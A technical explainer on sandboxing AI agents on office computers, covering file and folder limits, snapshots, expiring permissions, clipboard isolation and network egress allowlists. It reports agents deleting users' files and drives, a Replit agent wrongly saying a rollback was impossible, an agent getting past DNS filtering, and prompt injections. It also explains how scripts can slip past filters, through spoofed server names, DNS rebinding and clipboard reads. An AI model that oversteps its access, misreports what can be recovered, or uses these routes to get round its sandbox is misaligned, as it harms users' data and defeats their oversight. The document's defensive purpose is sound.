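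*Remediation* recounts that the agent did check its work by listing the old folder. It found no files and concluded that the move had succeeded, but a botched move also leaves the folder empty. When Gupta asked it to undo the change, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that an agent so wrong about what is on the disk shouldn't attempt the repair, and that recovery needs systems outside the agent.

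AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records a similar allegation, that Cowork deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos after the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked it to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. In a screenshot that Futurism quotes, the agent wrote that its script had run a forced delete command on what it took to be a separate, empty folder. Running such a script in a virtual machine doesn't protect the files, because the agent needs write access to the user's real folder to organise it.

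NDTV reported that the photos weren't in the Trash because the agent had deleted them through the terminal. A file manager moves deleted files to the Trash on a Mac or the Recycle Bin on Windows, but a delete command in a script makes a system call, and the kernel removes the file's name immediately.

A narrow scope limits some accidents. In *Agent wiped D*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user says they asked the editor's agent to delete some downloaded files. The first attempt failed because a program among them was still running. The agent then ran a stronger command with a badly quoted path, so the command targeted the whole D: drive and deleted about 80 GB. If the agent had been able to write only to the project folder, the same command could still have destroyed the project, but not the rest of the drive.

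### Files that other programs run or obey

Some files cause harm later, when another program opens them outside the sandbox. NVIDIA gives examples from programmers' machines. The shell runs `~/.zshrc` whenever it starts, so an agent that can write to the file can plant commands in it. Changing an address in the settings of Git or a download tool can redirect data to an attacker. A file of standing instructions for a coding agent, such as `CLAUDE.md`, can carry a prompt injection from one session to the next.

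NVIDIA therefore doesn't allow an agent to edit its own configuration, even if the user approves the change at a prompt. The user has to edit the file by hand. For other sensitive files outside the working folder, it recommends a company-wide list that individual users can't override.

Office computers have their own versions of these files. Windows starts whatever is in the user's Startup folder at login, macOS does something similar with files in `~/Library/LaunchAgents`, and Word loads its default template every time it opens. Anna's policy covers these because they are all outside Ledger.

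The ledger is harder to protect because it is a workbook, and workbooks can contain macros, small programs that run inside Excel with Anna's full rights. Excel normally shows a prompt before running macros, but once Anna has enabled them in a workbook on her own disk, Excel usually runs them without a prompt, even if they have changed. An agent allowed to edit the ledger could therefore add a macro that copies the bank statements the next time Anna opens the file.

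The kernel won't block such a macro, just as it won't block a false entry. Anna can keep the ledger in the `.xlsx` format, which can't hold macros, and set the harness to block saves in any other format. She would then lose any macros she uses herself. Formulas and links to outside data in an `.xlsx` file can still cause harm.

### Synchronised folders

OneDrive, iCloud Drive and similar services run a program that watches certain folders and copies every change to the provider's servers. If Ledger is one of these folders, anything written to it is also uploaded. A script with no network access could copy a confidential price list from Invoices into Ledger, and the synchronisation program would upload it using its own network access. The copy would go to Anna's cloud account, which is harmless if only she uses it, but if she shares the folder with her accountant and two clients, they would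 all receive the price list.

People may not realise that this applies to Desktop and Documents, which both Windows and macOS can synchronise. Synchronisation also brings files in, so anyone who can add a file to a shared folder can add text that the agent may read.

Synchronisation also spreads deletions. Davidov found no copy of the photos in iCloud because, dev.ua reports, the service had already synchronised the deletion. A synchronised folder is therefore a poor backup, though most services keep deleted files for a while. According to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*, users can recover files deleted from iCloud Drive within 30 days, unless they have permanently removed them. Davidov said that Apple's support staff helped him recover the photos through such a feature.

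For the invoice assistant, the simplest precaution is to keep its output folder outside any synchronised folder. Anna then has to move the finished ledger herself.

### Keeping a way back

The simplest remedy is to make the originals read-only. The assistant reads `2026.xlsx` and writes a new version to a separate folder, and Anna replaces the original when she is satisfied. This takes little disk space and works with every mechanism in the previous section. It suits tasks that produce a document but is awkward for sorting a desktop, where the originals have to move.

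A snapshot preserves the state of all or part of a disk at a given moment. The file system keeps the old data only where something changes later, so a snapshot takes almost no time to make and grows as more data changes. The current Mac file system supports snapshots, as do Windows and some Linux file systems. If the harness makes one before each task, Anna can get back a deleted photo folder. She should restore single files where possible, because restoring the whole disk would also undo her own work since the snapshot.

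The agent must not be able to delete the snapshots, and users shouldn't rely on it to tell them what can be recovered. Shortly before the Gemini incident, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his production database. Vanlightly notes that the agent said a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data.

Snapshots help after the damage. Captured writes keep changes away from the real files until someone accepts them. In the version that Wang and Zheng built into Sandlock, a supervising process outside the sandbox intercepts the script's file operations and redirects its writes to a private layer. When the script reads a file, the supervisor looks in that layer first and then in the real folder:

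```
real folder            2025.xlsx    2026.xlsx
private layer          2025.xlsx deleted
                       2026.xlsx, new version
                       summary.pdf, new file
what the script sees   2026.xlsx, new version    summary.pdf
```

When the script ends, the harness can commit the changes to the real folder, discard them or keep them for inspection. A preview of Gupta's task would have shown every file missing and one new file in their place. Capturing writes in a private layer also helps with macros and synchronised folders. If that layer is outside the synchronised folder, nothing uploads before the commit, and Anna won't open a tampered workbook by accident.

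This approach depends on Anna's attention. She can check one ledger if a tool shows her which cells changed, but she will probably skim a list of 180 moved files. NVIDIA likewise notes that users get used to approval prompts and accept them without reading. If Anna edits the ledger while the assistant is working on its own version, a careless commit overwrites her changes. Sandlock also can't take back an email or an upload. Wang and Zheng suggest holding web requests until the commit, but leave that as future work.

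### Grants that expire with the task

Most permissions last longer than they are needed. Anna might let the assistant read a supplier's contract to settle one disputed price, and the assistant could still open it weeks later. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies this problem in coding agents and presents Portico, a program that sits between the model and its tools and checks every tool call.

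Portico works from a contract that someone writes before the task starts. In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a time limit to one source file and then carry it over into a second. The contract opens the first file and its test from the start, lets the agent request the second, and forbids a file of packaging notes. For Anna, a contract of this kind might read:

```
open from the start    read Invoices; read and write Ledger
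open on request        read Contracts/supplier.pdf
                       ends when Anna accepts the invoice
never                  Bank
```

If a request for a file matches a rule in the contract, Portico creates a handle, an opaque reference tied to that file, that kind of access and the current episode of work. The request itself doesn't open the file, but the model can use the handle from its next step. When the episode ends, Portico removes the handle from the list of available actions and rejects any attempt to reuse it. Only a trusted event, such as a test that Portico ran itself or a person's approval, can end an episode, so the model can't end one by saying it has finished.

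Santos-Grueiro tested Portico mainly with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open model. One set of 17 scenarios put tempting but forbidden files within reach. Another set of 37 tasks consisted of legitimate repairs, many of which needed files beyond the initial scope. The model attempted each one five times:

| | Full access | Fixed allowlist | Coarse sandbox | Portico without grants | Portico with grants |
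|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action carried out (17 scenarios) | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Task completed (37 tasks) | 97% | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same contract determined what Portico blocked and what counted as forbidden. The second row is more informative. It shows that a narrow fixed scope made most of the work impossible and that temporary grants recovered most of what was lost.

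To isolate the effect of expiry, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a copy that issued the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten test runs. Afterwards, the copy allowed the old permission to be reused in every run, while Portico always refused it. In six more cases, the model received a planted instruction to reuse an expired permission for a file write, a change to Git's data or a network connection. All six attempts succeeded under the copy and none under Portico.

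These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't show how often an agent would misuse an old permission in ordinary work. In the main test on 14 tasks from real software projects, the model did nothing forbidden under any condition, including full access. Expiry also reduced task completion in a supplementary test on real projects, where Portico completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model and the version without expiry completed all 42. Some contracts closed too early or offered no way to renew a grant, and some models didn't request a new one.

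Good contracts may be harder to write for office work. A computer can often run a test to check whether a programming task is finished, but Anna decides when her invoice is done. She may therefore have to click to approve each grant, which brings back the problem of careless approval. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write and didn't test office connectors.

Expiry also works better for writing than for reading. Once the model has read the supplier's contract, the text stays in the conversation after Portico withdraws the file. The harness would have to start a new conversation to remove the text.

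Portico checks tool calls, so it can't control a script that opens files directly. A harness can combine Portico with the kernel's limits by starting a new process for each step, with rules for that step only. Those rules disappear when the process ends, provided it leaves no child processes running, but an ACL entry for a separate agent account stays until someone deletes it.

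## Can an agent be kept away from the clipboard?

Folder rules don't cover the clipboard, because it isn't a file in any folder. Suppose Anna has just copied her online-banking password out of her password manager. The invoice script can't open the password manager's files, but it could print the copied password with one command: `Get-Clipboard` in Windows PowerShell, `pbpaste` on a Mac, `wl-paste` or `xclip` on many Linux desktops. Whether that command works depends on checks separate from the folder rules.

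### What the clipboard holds, and the two risks

Programs in a logged-in session share the clipboard. When Anna copies something, the program she is using offers it, often in several formats, such as plain text, formatted text and an image. The program she pastes into takes the format that suits it best. People copy passwords, login codes, bank account numbers, home addresses and screenshots, and each item normally stays on the clipboard until the next copy replaces it. Copied files are less exposed, because the clipboard usually holds only their paths, and a confined script still can't open the files.

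On a traditional desktop, a program can read the clipboard at any time, even if Anna hasn't pressed Ctrl+V. It can also ask the system to notify it of each change.

An agent can therefore read what Anna copied. A script that follows the white text could check the clipboard every second and collect the results. Even without an attack, if a tool returns the clipboard's contents to the model, a copied password goes to the model's provider with the rest of the conversation. If she copied text from a web page, it may also contain another prompt injection.

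The other risk is that harmful text is planted on the clipboard. Suppose Anna copies a supplier's account number to paste into her bank's payment form, and a script replaces it with a different number. Criminals have used this trick with cryptocurrency addresses for years, because few people compare long strings of characters. A planted command is also dangerous, because some terminals run pasted text as soon as it contains a line break. PolicyLayer, a vendor of controls for agent tools, rates a clipboard-writing tool as a medium risk and considers the direct damage small compared with that from financial operations. That rating seems too low for an office assistant, because the changed number could lead Anna to send the payment to the wrong account herself.

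The available evidence covers how the controls work, but not how often agents do either of these things or how many passwords they have read.

### Windows

Microsoft's *About Window Stations and Desktops* explains that Windows keeps the clipboard in a window station, an object that also contains one or more desktops. Everything Anna sees on her screen belongs to one station, so her programs share one clipboard. A process needs a specific right on the station to use the clipboard, but the programs she starts normally have that right.

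Running the script under a separate account may not help. If the harness uses the standard Windows function for starting a program with another account's password, the script joins Anna's window station by default, and Windows gives it the permission it needs. InvoiceAgent could then read the banking password from the clipboard even though it couldn't open the Bank folder.

A job object closes this gap. It is a group of processes under common limits, and a process's children normally join its group. Microsoft's *JOBOBJECT_BASIC_UI_RESTRICTIONS structure (winnt.h)* lists separate limits for reading and writing the clipboard, both available since at least Windows XP. A harness would use them like this:

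```
create a job object
set its limits            no clipboard reading, no clipboard writing
start the script, suspended
put the script in the job
let the script run
```

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) translates one policy file into whatever restrictions the computer's operating system offers. The file's clipboard setting can be none, read, write or all, and the default is none, according to the blog post *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)* (2026). In *MXC Internals*, Holmwood (2026) found from the source code that MXC starts the script suspended so that it can't read anything before the limits apply. Microsoft also wrote a test program that runs inside the container and confirms that forbidden clipboard operations fail.

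A script barred from the clipboard might still send a simulated Ctrl+V to another program. MXC limits simulated keystrokes, but Holmwood notes that it omits this limit on older builds of Windows that don't support it. The omission matters little unless someone turns off another default protection so that an agent can use windows. That protection blocks the script from the whole part of the kernel that handles windows, input and the clipboard.

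MXC was in preview during the summer of 2026, and Microsoft warned users not to treat any of its profiles as a security boundary. According to the blog post, the preview silently ignored some policies. Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October and published the first stable release a day later, according to personal notes titled *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*. None of the underlying sandboxes changed when the warning was removed, according to the same notes, and their author still treats MXC as a guardrail against accidents. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reports that MXC is now generally available on Windows 11.

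Windows can block the clipboard for one process, but only if the harness requests it. Users of the Windows version of OpenClaw, one of the assistants that Pirch and colleagues tested, can set the clipboard permission themselves, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft integriert OpenClaw in Windows 11*.

### Linux

The Linux kernel has no clipboard. The display server, an ordinary program that draws windows and passes on keystrokes, arranges the transfer of copied data between programs. Most Linux desktops use either the X11 design or the newer Wayland.

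Under X11, the copied data stays with the program it came from:

1. Anna copies a password, and the password manager tells the display server that it owns the selection named CLIPBOARD.
2. Another program asks the server for the contents.
3. The server forwards the request to the password manager.
4. The password manager hands over the password.

Any program connected to the X11 server can request the selection's contents, or claim the selection and replace them with its own, without Anna pressing a key. X11 also has a second selection, PRIMARY, which holds whatever text the user last highlighted with the mouse, so Anna can expose a line of a bank statement just by highlighting it.

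A Wayland display server, called a compositor, offers the clipboard only to the program whose window has keyboard focus, the window receiving Anna's typing. To put something on the clipboard, a program must refer to a recent input event, such as a key press. A background script has no focused window and receives no key presses, so it can't read or change the clipboard this way.

Clipboard managers, which keep a list of everything the user copies, can't work under that rule. Many compositors, including KDE's and Sway, therefore offer an interface called data control, which doesn't require focus. `wl-paste` uses it where it exists. Elsewhere, the command briefly opens a tiny window to get focus, so the rule doesn't reliably stop a script that can create windows. Compositors can deny data control to programs that a packaging system such as Flatpak has marked as sandboxed, but a script that a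 harness starts directly isn't marked this way unless the harness arranges it.

Cutting the script off from the display server altogether is safer. Programs connect to the server through a socket, a local connection point that usually has an address in the file tree. The bubblewrap sandbox from the invoice example contains only `/usr`, Invoices and Ledger, so the script can't find the Wayland socket. Some X11 servers also listen at an address outside the file tree, and bubblewrap blocks that only if the script gets its own network namespace, a separate view of the network. Landlock can block both kinds of address, but only on recent kernels.

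Anna's default protection depends on her distribution. GNOME has dropped its X11 session, and KDE announced in November 2025 that its Plasma desktop would do the same in version 6.8. Older long-term releases will keep X11 in use for years. Even under Wayland, X11 programs run through a compatibility server, where they can still read each other's selections.

### macOS

Apple calls the clipboard the pasteboard, and a system service manages it. In 2025, 9to5Mac described how Mac applications could read it without the user's knowledge or permission. The App Sandbox doesn't prevent this, because sandboxed applications can still access the general pasteboard.

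Apple then announced an alert for such reads, which developers could try in macOS 15.4. *Pasteboard Privacy Preview in macOS 15.4* quotes Apple's notes, which say the alert appears only if the access "wasn't a result of someone's input" on an element that the system considers related to pasting. Anna sees no alert when she chooses Paste from a menu, but if an assistant reads the pasteboard by itself, she sees one and can allow or refuse the access. An application can check whether its access is always allowed, never allowed or subject to an alert. It can also find out what kind of data is on the pasteboard without reading the data. heise online's *More warning dialogs ahead* gives the example of a mail program that checks whether the pasteboard holds an email address before requesting it.

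A developer whose data-loss prevention product scans what employees paste into web pages turned on the preview and saw the alert almost immediately. In *No MDM settings to control macOS pasteboard privacy?*, a post on Apple's forum, the developer asked why administrators had no setting to approve such a program in advance. The developer assumed that the feature would arrive with macOS 26. It is unclear whether every Mac in late 2026 shows the alert by default, so a firm should test its own machines before relying on it.

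The alert also covers only reading the clipboard, so it doesn't protect against text planted there. And an assistant that controls the keyboard may be able to press Command+V in a way that macOS registers as a person pasting.

Seatbelt can block scripts from the clipboard more firmly. A process has to contact the pasteboard service to read or write the clipboard, and a Seatbelt profile can block that contact. A profile that blocks everything it doesn't explicitly allow, like the one for the invoice script, needs no separate rule for this.

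### What phones and separated desktops gave up

Phones restricted background reading earlier. Since Android 10, released in 2019, only the app in focus and the user's chosen keyboard can read the clipboard. The change broke background clipboard managers. It also ended automatic copying from phone to computer in tools such as KDE Connect, where users now have to press a button to send an item.

Starting with iOS 14 in 2020, iPhones displayed a notice after an application read the clipboard, and the notices soon revealed that TikTok and other popular applications were reading it repeatedly. In iOS 16, Apple replaced the notice with a permission prompt that appears before an application reads the clipboard. Users complained about the number of prompts, and Apple added a setting to allow or refuse each application permanently. Developers can avoid the prompt by using a paste button that the system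 draws. Tapping that button both selects the item and grants access to it, much as the powerbox does with files.

Qubes OS, a desktop system for people with high security needs, restricts clipboard access much more tightly. It divides the computer into virtual machines, such as one for banking and another for web browsing, each with its own clipboard. To move text between them, the user copies it and presses Ctrl+Shift+C to place it on a shared clipboard. The user then clicks a window in the other machine, presses Ctrl+Shift+V, which also empties the shared clipboard, and pastes. Software outside the virtual machines handles Ctrl+Shift+C and Ctrl+Shift+V, so a program inside one can't trigger them. Each transfer takes two extra keystrokes and loses formatting and images, because only plain text crosses.

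Trusted Solaris, which Sun Microsystems built for military and intelligence users, put a sensitivity label on every window. Copying between windows with the same label worked normally. If the labels differed, the system stopped the transfer and asked for confirmation, which only users with a special authorisation could give. An administrator had to set everyone's labels and authorisations in advance, which few ordinary offices would do. Oracle later acquired Sun and removed the labelled desktop in Solaris 11.4.

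This kind of separation could be less work with an agent than it was for those users. On Qubes, a person who separates banking from browsing has to copy text between the two by hand all day. An assistant can do most of its copying within its own area, so Anna has to act only when something passes between the assistant and her.

### Copying a total while a password is on the clipboard

The assistant has to enter an invoice total of 1,284.50 in the ledger while Anna's password is on the clipboard. If the ledger is a workbook in a folder, a script can write the number into the cell without using the clipboard. The assistant needs the clipboard mainly when it works through application windows, for instance if the ledger is inside an accounting program that has no file it can edit. It then selects the total in a PDF viewer, copies it, clicks on a field in the accounting program and pastes.

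With one shared clipboard, this can go wrong without any attack. Microsoft's *About the Clipboard* states that each copy destroys the previous content:

```
assistant copies the total           clipboard: 1,284.50
Anna copies her bank password        clipboard: the password
assistant pastes into the ledger     the ledger now holds the password
```

If the assistant then mails the ledger to the accountant, the password goes too. If the assistant copies after Anna does, she pastes an invoice total into her bank's login page, which is only annoying. Some automation tools save the clipboard before using it and restore it afterwards, but saving it means reading the password, and restoring it doesn't help if Anna copies something in between.

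Denying the assistant both read and write access to the clipboard avoids the collision. The harness can type the total into the field instead of pasting it. Typing works for a number but is slow for a long table and useless for an image.

On Windows, a harness can give the assistant a private clipboard by creating a second window station and assigning the script to it. But Microsoft's *Window Stations* explains that only the interactive station can display windows or receive input, so this suits scripts rather than a PDF viewer and an accounting program. Those need a separate session, such as one of MXC's session containers, which Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes as having their own desktop and clipboard. On Linux, a second display server running in a window has much the same effect.

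An approved transfer suits cases where something has to pass between Anna and the assistant. A service outside the sandbox shows her the item and its direction, then moves it once she agrees. The service should keep the exact content it displayed, because otherwise a script could change the item between her approval and the paste. It should also move only plain text, as Qubes does. The clipboard can hold formatted and plain versions of the same item that differ, so Anna might approve one and paste the other.

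| | Can the assistant get the password? | Can it disturb what Anna pastes? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared clipboard | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Denial | No | No | No copying of images or formatted tables between programs |
| Private clipboard | No | No | A separate environment, and another way to hand results to Anna |
| Approved transfer | Only if Anna approves it | Only if Anna approves it | A decision each time, which she may make carelessly |

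The invoice assistant's scripts rarely need the clipboard, so denying them access seems the right default. If the assistant works through windows, it needs a private clipboard, with approved transfers for the few items that move in or out. Asking Anna about every paste would interrupt her, as early iOS 16 interrupted its users, and lead to the careless approvals that NVIDIA describes.

### What a clipboard rule misses

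Clipboard history keeps copied items after newer ones replace them on the clipboard. On Windows, once the user has turned the feature on, pressing Windows+V shows a list of recently copied items (Ask Leo!, *What Is the Clipboard?*). macOS 26 added a clipboard history to Spotlight. A password that Anna copied this morning may still be in the history. Password managers can mark an item so that Windows leaves it out, but a password copied from an email has no such mark. Programs can read the Windows history through a separate interface, so a test of a clipboard block should cover the history too.

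Windows can send copied items to a user's other computers through Microsoft's servers, and Apple's Universal Clipboard briefly shares them with nearby devices on the same account. An agent on Anna's Mac could therefore read a login code she copies on her phone, and text planted on the Mac's clipboard could reach her phone.

Remote connections can undo a deliberate separation. Windows Sandbox, the disposable virtual machine, has its own clipboard but shares it with the host unless an administrator turns this off, according to Microsoft's *Policy CSP*. If Anna runs the assistant on a remote computer and connects to check on it, the connection may share her clipboard with the remote session too. She can turn this off in the connection's settings. Administrators can also restrict sharing to one direction and to certain types of data (Microsoft, 2024). For the invoice assistant, they could allow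 text out of the remote session and nothing in.

Drag and drop moves data between programs without changing the clipboard on any of the three systems, so a rule about copying may not cover it. The risk is small if only Anna can drag things, but grows if the agent controls the mouse. Screenshots are a simpler way to avoid such a rule. In its guidance for the Edge browser, Microsoft warns that people can use them to bypass clipboard restrictions and recommends turning on screenshot and clipboard protections together. An agent that sees the screen can read an account number there even if nobody copies it.

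An agent allowed to put a supplier's account number on Anna's clipboard can also put a wrong one there, just as an agent allowed to write to the ledger can make false entries. A check where she pastes the number may help more than a clipboard rule. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer, which would probably expose a swapped number even if every clipboard rule had allowed it.

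## How does a computer enforce a list of permitted network destinations?

Suppose Anna's supplier stops mailing its invoices and puts them on a website, `portal.supplier.example`. She wants the invoice script to download them from that site and contact no other server. Her rule is an egress allowlist, a list of the only network destinations the system lets a process contact. She writes the server's name in the rule, but when the script opens a connection, its system call contains only a number for the server and another for the service, so the kernel has no name to compare with the rule.

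### Names, addresses and ports

The server's number is its IP address, here 203.0.113.20, and the service's number is its port. Encrypted web pages normally use port 443, and mail uses other ports. Most programs send data over TCP, which first sets up a connection and then delivers everything in order. UDP sends single packets without any setup, and some newer web traffic uses it.

Programs find addresses through the Domain Name System (DNS). The script sends the name `portal.supplier.example` to a DNS server, receives 203.0.113.20 and then makes the system call to connect. The kernel treats the two steps as unrelated. The steps often come from different processes, because a shared system service sends the lookups for many programs.

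An administrator could look up the portal's address once and write 203.0.113.20 into the rule. That works for a server that keeps its address, but many websites change theirs often. Large hosting companies also put many sites behind one address. If the portal shares its address this way, the rule also permits connections to every other site at that address, possibly including one that an attacker has rented. Wang and Zheng warn that even an address permitted for calls to a model provider may also lead to an attacker's service.

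Some firms filter DNS lookups, so their server gives out addresses only for approved names. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted DNS servers because a lookup can itself carry data out. DNS filtering shouldn't be the only barrier. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI halted a training run in September 2026 after an agent got past DNS filtering.

### The server name in an encrypted connection

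Almost all web traffic now uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts connections and lets the client check the server's identity. The server proves its name with a certificate, a statement signed by an organisation that the client trusts. A server that hosts many sites needs to select the right certificate, so the client puts the site's name in its first message. It sends that message before the two sides have agreed on a key, so the name travels in plain text. The network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer examines a recorded connection in which anyone can read `www.langtag.net` in the fourth packet.

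A filter can wait for this message and compare the name in it with Anna's list. But the script supplies the name, and a malicious script can write an approved name while connecting to a different server. A more secure filter also checks that the address belongs to the name.

In March 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued one for hiding the server name. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* describes this name as perhaps the most sensitive item that TLS 1.3, the current version, still sends unencrypted. With Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), the client encrypts its first message using a key that the server's operator publishes. The client needs that key before it connects, so a companion standard from the IETF (2026) distributes it through DNS.

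ECH protects people against surveillance and censorship by encrypting the name of the site they connect to. Bortzmeyer notes that Russia uses the unencrypted name to block sites. But ECH also hides the name from a firm's own filter, which can then read only a general name that the hosting company uses for all its sites. A firm can remove the ECH keys from its DNS server's answers, and most clients then go back to sending the name in plain text. A better option is to check the name on Anna's computer before encryption starts.

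### Tying a connection to a process

Filtering on the office router has another drawback. The router can't distinguish Anna's browser, which has to reach almost any site, from the invoice script, which has to reach only one. Her own computer can, because the kernel records which process opens each connection.

The Windows firewall relies on a part of the kernel called the Windows Filtering Platform. According to Microsoft's *Application Layer Enforcement (ALE)*, only one group of the platform's layers can filter by program and by account. These layers check a connection when a process opens it. Once Windows has allowed the connection, its later traffic passes without another check unless a policy change triggers one, as Microsoft explains in its notes on reauthorisation.

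The sample code in Microsoft's *Permitting and Blocking Applications and Users* builds a filter from an account, the full path of a program file, or both. The path is a poor way to single out an agent because other programs may share it. If the invoice script runs in Python, a rule for `python.exe` also affects every other Python program that Anna uses. Wiesen had this problem with Codex when he wanted to block only one run of `python.exe` and any processes it started. A separate account solved it for Codex, and a rule for the separate account InvoiceAgent does the same here.

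Neither of these filters contains a website's name. Windows Firewall can add one through a feature that Microsoft calls dynamic keywords. An administrator enters the name, and a component of Microsoft's antivirus software watches the DNS answers that reach the computer and copies matching addresses into the rule:

```
rule                     allow portal.supplier.example   (no addresses yet)
script looks up name     answer: 203.0.113.20
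Windows updates rule     allow 203.0.113.20
script connects          203.0.113.20, port 443   -> allowed
```

The component passes on the DNS answer without waiting for the rule update to finish, so a fast program can be refused if it tries to connect too soon. Most programs then try again. The feature also requires administrators to turn off encrypted DNS lookups, because Windows has to read the answers. Restarting the computer erases all the addresses.

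Such rules work better for allowing than for blocking. If everything else is blocked and Windows doesn't yet have the portal's address, the script can't connect. If Anna wants to block one harmful site and leave the rest open, her rule does nothing until some program looks up that site, and a program that already has the address may never look it up. Either rule becomes a list of addresses, so it also covers any other site at the same address.

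macOS allows a specially authorised application to act as a content filter for the whole computer. Apple requires its developer to declare a content-filter capability, and macOS then calls a function in the filter for each new connection. *Network is not working when over 50MB size file upload smb*, a developer's post on Apple's forum, includes an example. The filter receives an audit token, which identifies the process that opened the connection, together with the addresses at both ends. It can allow the connection, drop it, or have macOS pass it the data for inspection.

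The filter's code determines what happens when information is missing. In the forum example, the filter allows a connection that has no audit token. That may be acceptable for measuring traffic, but a filter for an agent should refuse any connection it can't attribute. It also has to recognise the invoice script when the token points to a general program such as Python, for instance by tracing the process back to the harness that started it.

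Seatbelt is easier for a harness to use, because the same profile that limits the script's folders can also block its network access or restrict it to certain ports on the same computer. The profile can't list outside servers, so Seatbelt alone can't enforce Anna's rule.

On Linux, an administrator can write firewall rules for an account, such as InvoiceAgent, or for a control group, which is a named set of processes. Any process started by a member of the group normally belongs to the group too. With control groups, the administrator can apply different rules to two scripts that both run under Anna's account. Either kind of rule can specify an address and a port.

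A harness can also start the script in its own network namespace, which initially has no connection to the outside. Any attempt to reach a server, over any protocol, fails because there is no route until someone with sufficient rights connects the namespace to another network.

A program can use Landlock without administrator rights, but Landlock's network rules specify only ports. If Anna allows TCP port 443, the script can reach the supplier's portal and any other web server that uses that port. Version 4 introduced these rules for TCP only, so a program could still send data over UDP. In June, Salaün submitted UDP rules for Linux 7.2 (*Landlock update for v7.2-rc1*, 2026), and they are part of version 10. Igalia's *Linux 7.2 Released* (2026) dates the finished kernel to August, so many computers won't have the UDP rules yet.

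*landlock: Add UDP bind() access control* (Matthieu Buffet, 2026) explains that, under the new UDP rules, the kernel checks local ports when a program sets up a socket, the kernel's handle for network traffic, and not at each ordinary send or receive. File permissions are similarly checked when a program opens a file. A harness should therefore close its open sockets as well as its open files before it starts a script.

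| Mechanism | Which processes it covers | How it describes a destination | Who can set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Filtering Platform | An account, a program file, or both | Address and port; names through DNS answers | An administrator |
| Content filter (macOS) | Any process, as the filter's code decides | Address or name, and port | An authorised application |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | A process and its children | Everything, nothing, or ports on the same computer | Any program that starts another |
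| Firewall (Linux) | An account or a control group | Address and port | An administrator |
| Network namespace (Linux) | A process and its children | No outside destination unless someone adds a path | Any program, where the distribution permits it |
| Landlock (Linux) | A process and its later children | Port only | Any program, for itself |

### One path out through a proxy

The mechanisms that a harness can set without an administrator can all block nearly all network traffic, but none of them can filter it by domain name. Vendors therefore use them to remove the script's direct network access and leave it one path to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the script's behalf.

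For the invoice script, the process looks like this:

1. The harness starts a proxy with Anna's list. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and accepts requests at one port on her computer.
2. The harness starts the script with a kernel rule that blocks every destination except that port. It also sets `HTTPS_PROXY`, an environment variable in which many programs look for a proxy's address.
3. The script connects to the proxy and sends it the request `CONNECT portal.supplier.example:443`.
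4. The proxy compares the name and port with the list. If they aren't there, it returns an error and makes no connection.
5. If they are, the proxy looks up the address itself and connects.
6. The script and the portal set up TLS through the proxy, which copies the encrypted data in both directions without being able to read it.

The proxy gets the name from the script and makes the connection itself, so it doesn't have to infer which DNS lookup produced which address. The script doesn't need DNS. The harness runs outside the sandbox and has its own connection to the model, so the script's list doesn't have to include the model provider's servers.

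The single path works differently on each operating system. On macOS, a Seatbelt profile allows only the proxy's port. On Linux, the harness can place a local socket inside the script's otherwise empty network namespace and forward its data to the proxy. On Windows, a filter for the script's account can block other destinations.

The environment variable is only a convenience. A program can ignore it and open a connection itself, as Wiesen's first Windows sandbox for Codex showed. It had no firewall rule, so it set `HTTPS_PROXY` to a port where nothing was listening, in the hope that downloads would fail. It also put dummy versions of two remote-access programs ahead of the real ones. Wiesen called this protection "advisory", because a program with its own network code would get past it even without meaning to. With a kernel rule in place, the same program fails:

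```
uses the proxy, asks for portal.supplier.example   -> on the list, connected
uses the proxy, asks for files.example             -> not on the list, refused
ignores the proxy, connects to 198.51.100.7        -> kernel refuses
```

That protects Anna, but it also breaks legitimate software that doesn't use web proxies, including many mail programs. SOCKS5, a more general kind of proxy, can carry other traffic if the program supports it. OpenAI found that DNS tools on macOS ignored the proxy settings and that Codex's sandbox blocked their lookups. Its fix lets programs send DNS requests directly, but only if the user has enabled access to local networks. This exception makes sense for a programmer who works with a company's internal servers, but an invoice assistant doesn't need it, and it would let the script bypass the list of names.

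Codex now includes a proxy for commands in its sandbox, described in Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026). OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the proxy's rules. An exact name matches only itself, while `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com` but not `example.com`. A rule that denies a name always overrides one that allows it. An empty list blocks every outside destination.

Users can still misconfigure it, because network access and the proxy have separate switches and both are off by default. Commands stay offline if a user turns on only the proxy, but if the user turns on only network access, they can reach the whole internet and no list applies. According to OpenAI's account of running Codex safely, its staff use a managed policy that allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

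A proxy has more access to Anna's network than the script does, which an attacker could try to exploit. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the owner of a permitted name points it to an outside server when the proxy first checks it, then changes the DNS record to the address of Anna's router. The proxy might then connect to the router for the script. Codex looks up each name before allowing it and refuses private addresses, even for names on the list. OpenAI describes this check as a best effort, because the address could change before the proxy connects. To close this gap, the proxy would have to connect to the exact address it checked.

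A script could also get around the list if the portal's host serves other sites at the same address. It could ask the proxy to connect to the portal, then name one of those other sites in its TLS message. A stricter proxy can read that message and refuse the connection if the names differ, but Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) would hide the second name.

### How Sandlock divides the work

Sandlock, the Linux sandbox that can also hold back file changes, combines fixed rules in the kernel with a supervisor that evaluates individual requests. Wang and Zheng's principle is that the earliest part of the system that can make a decision reliably should make it. If no part can, Sandlock refuses the operation.

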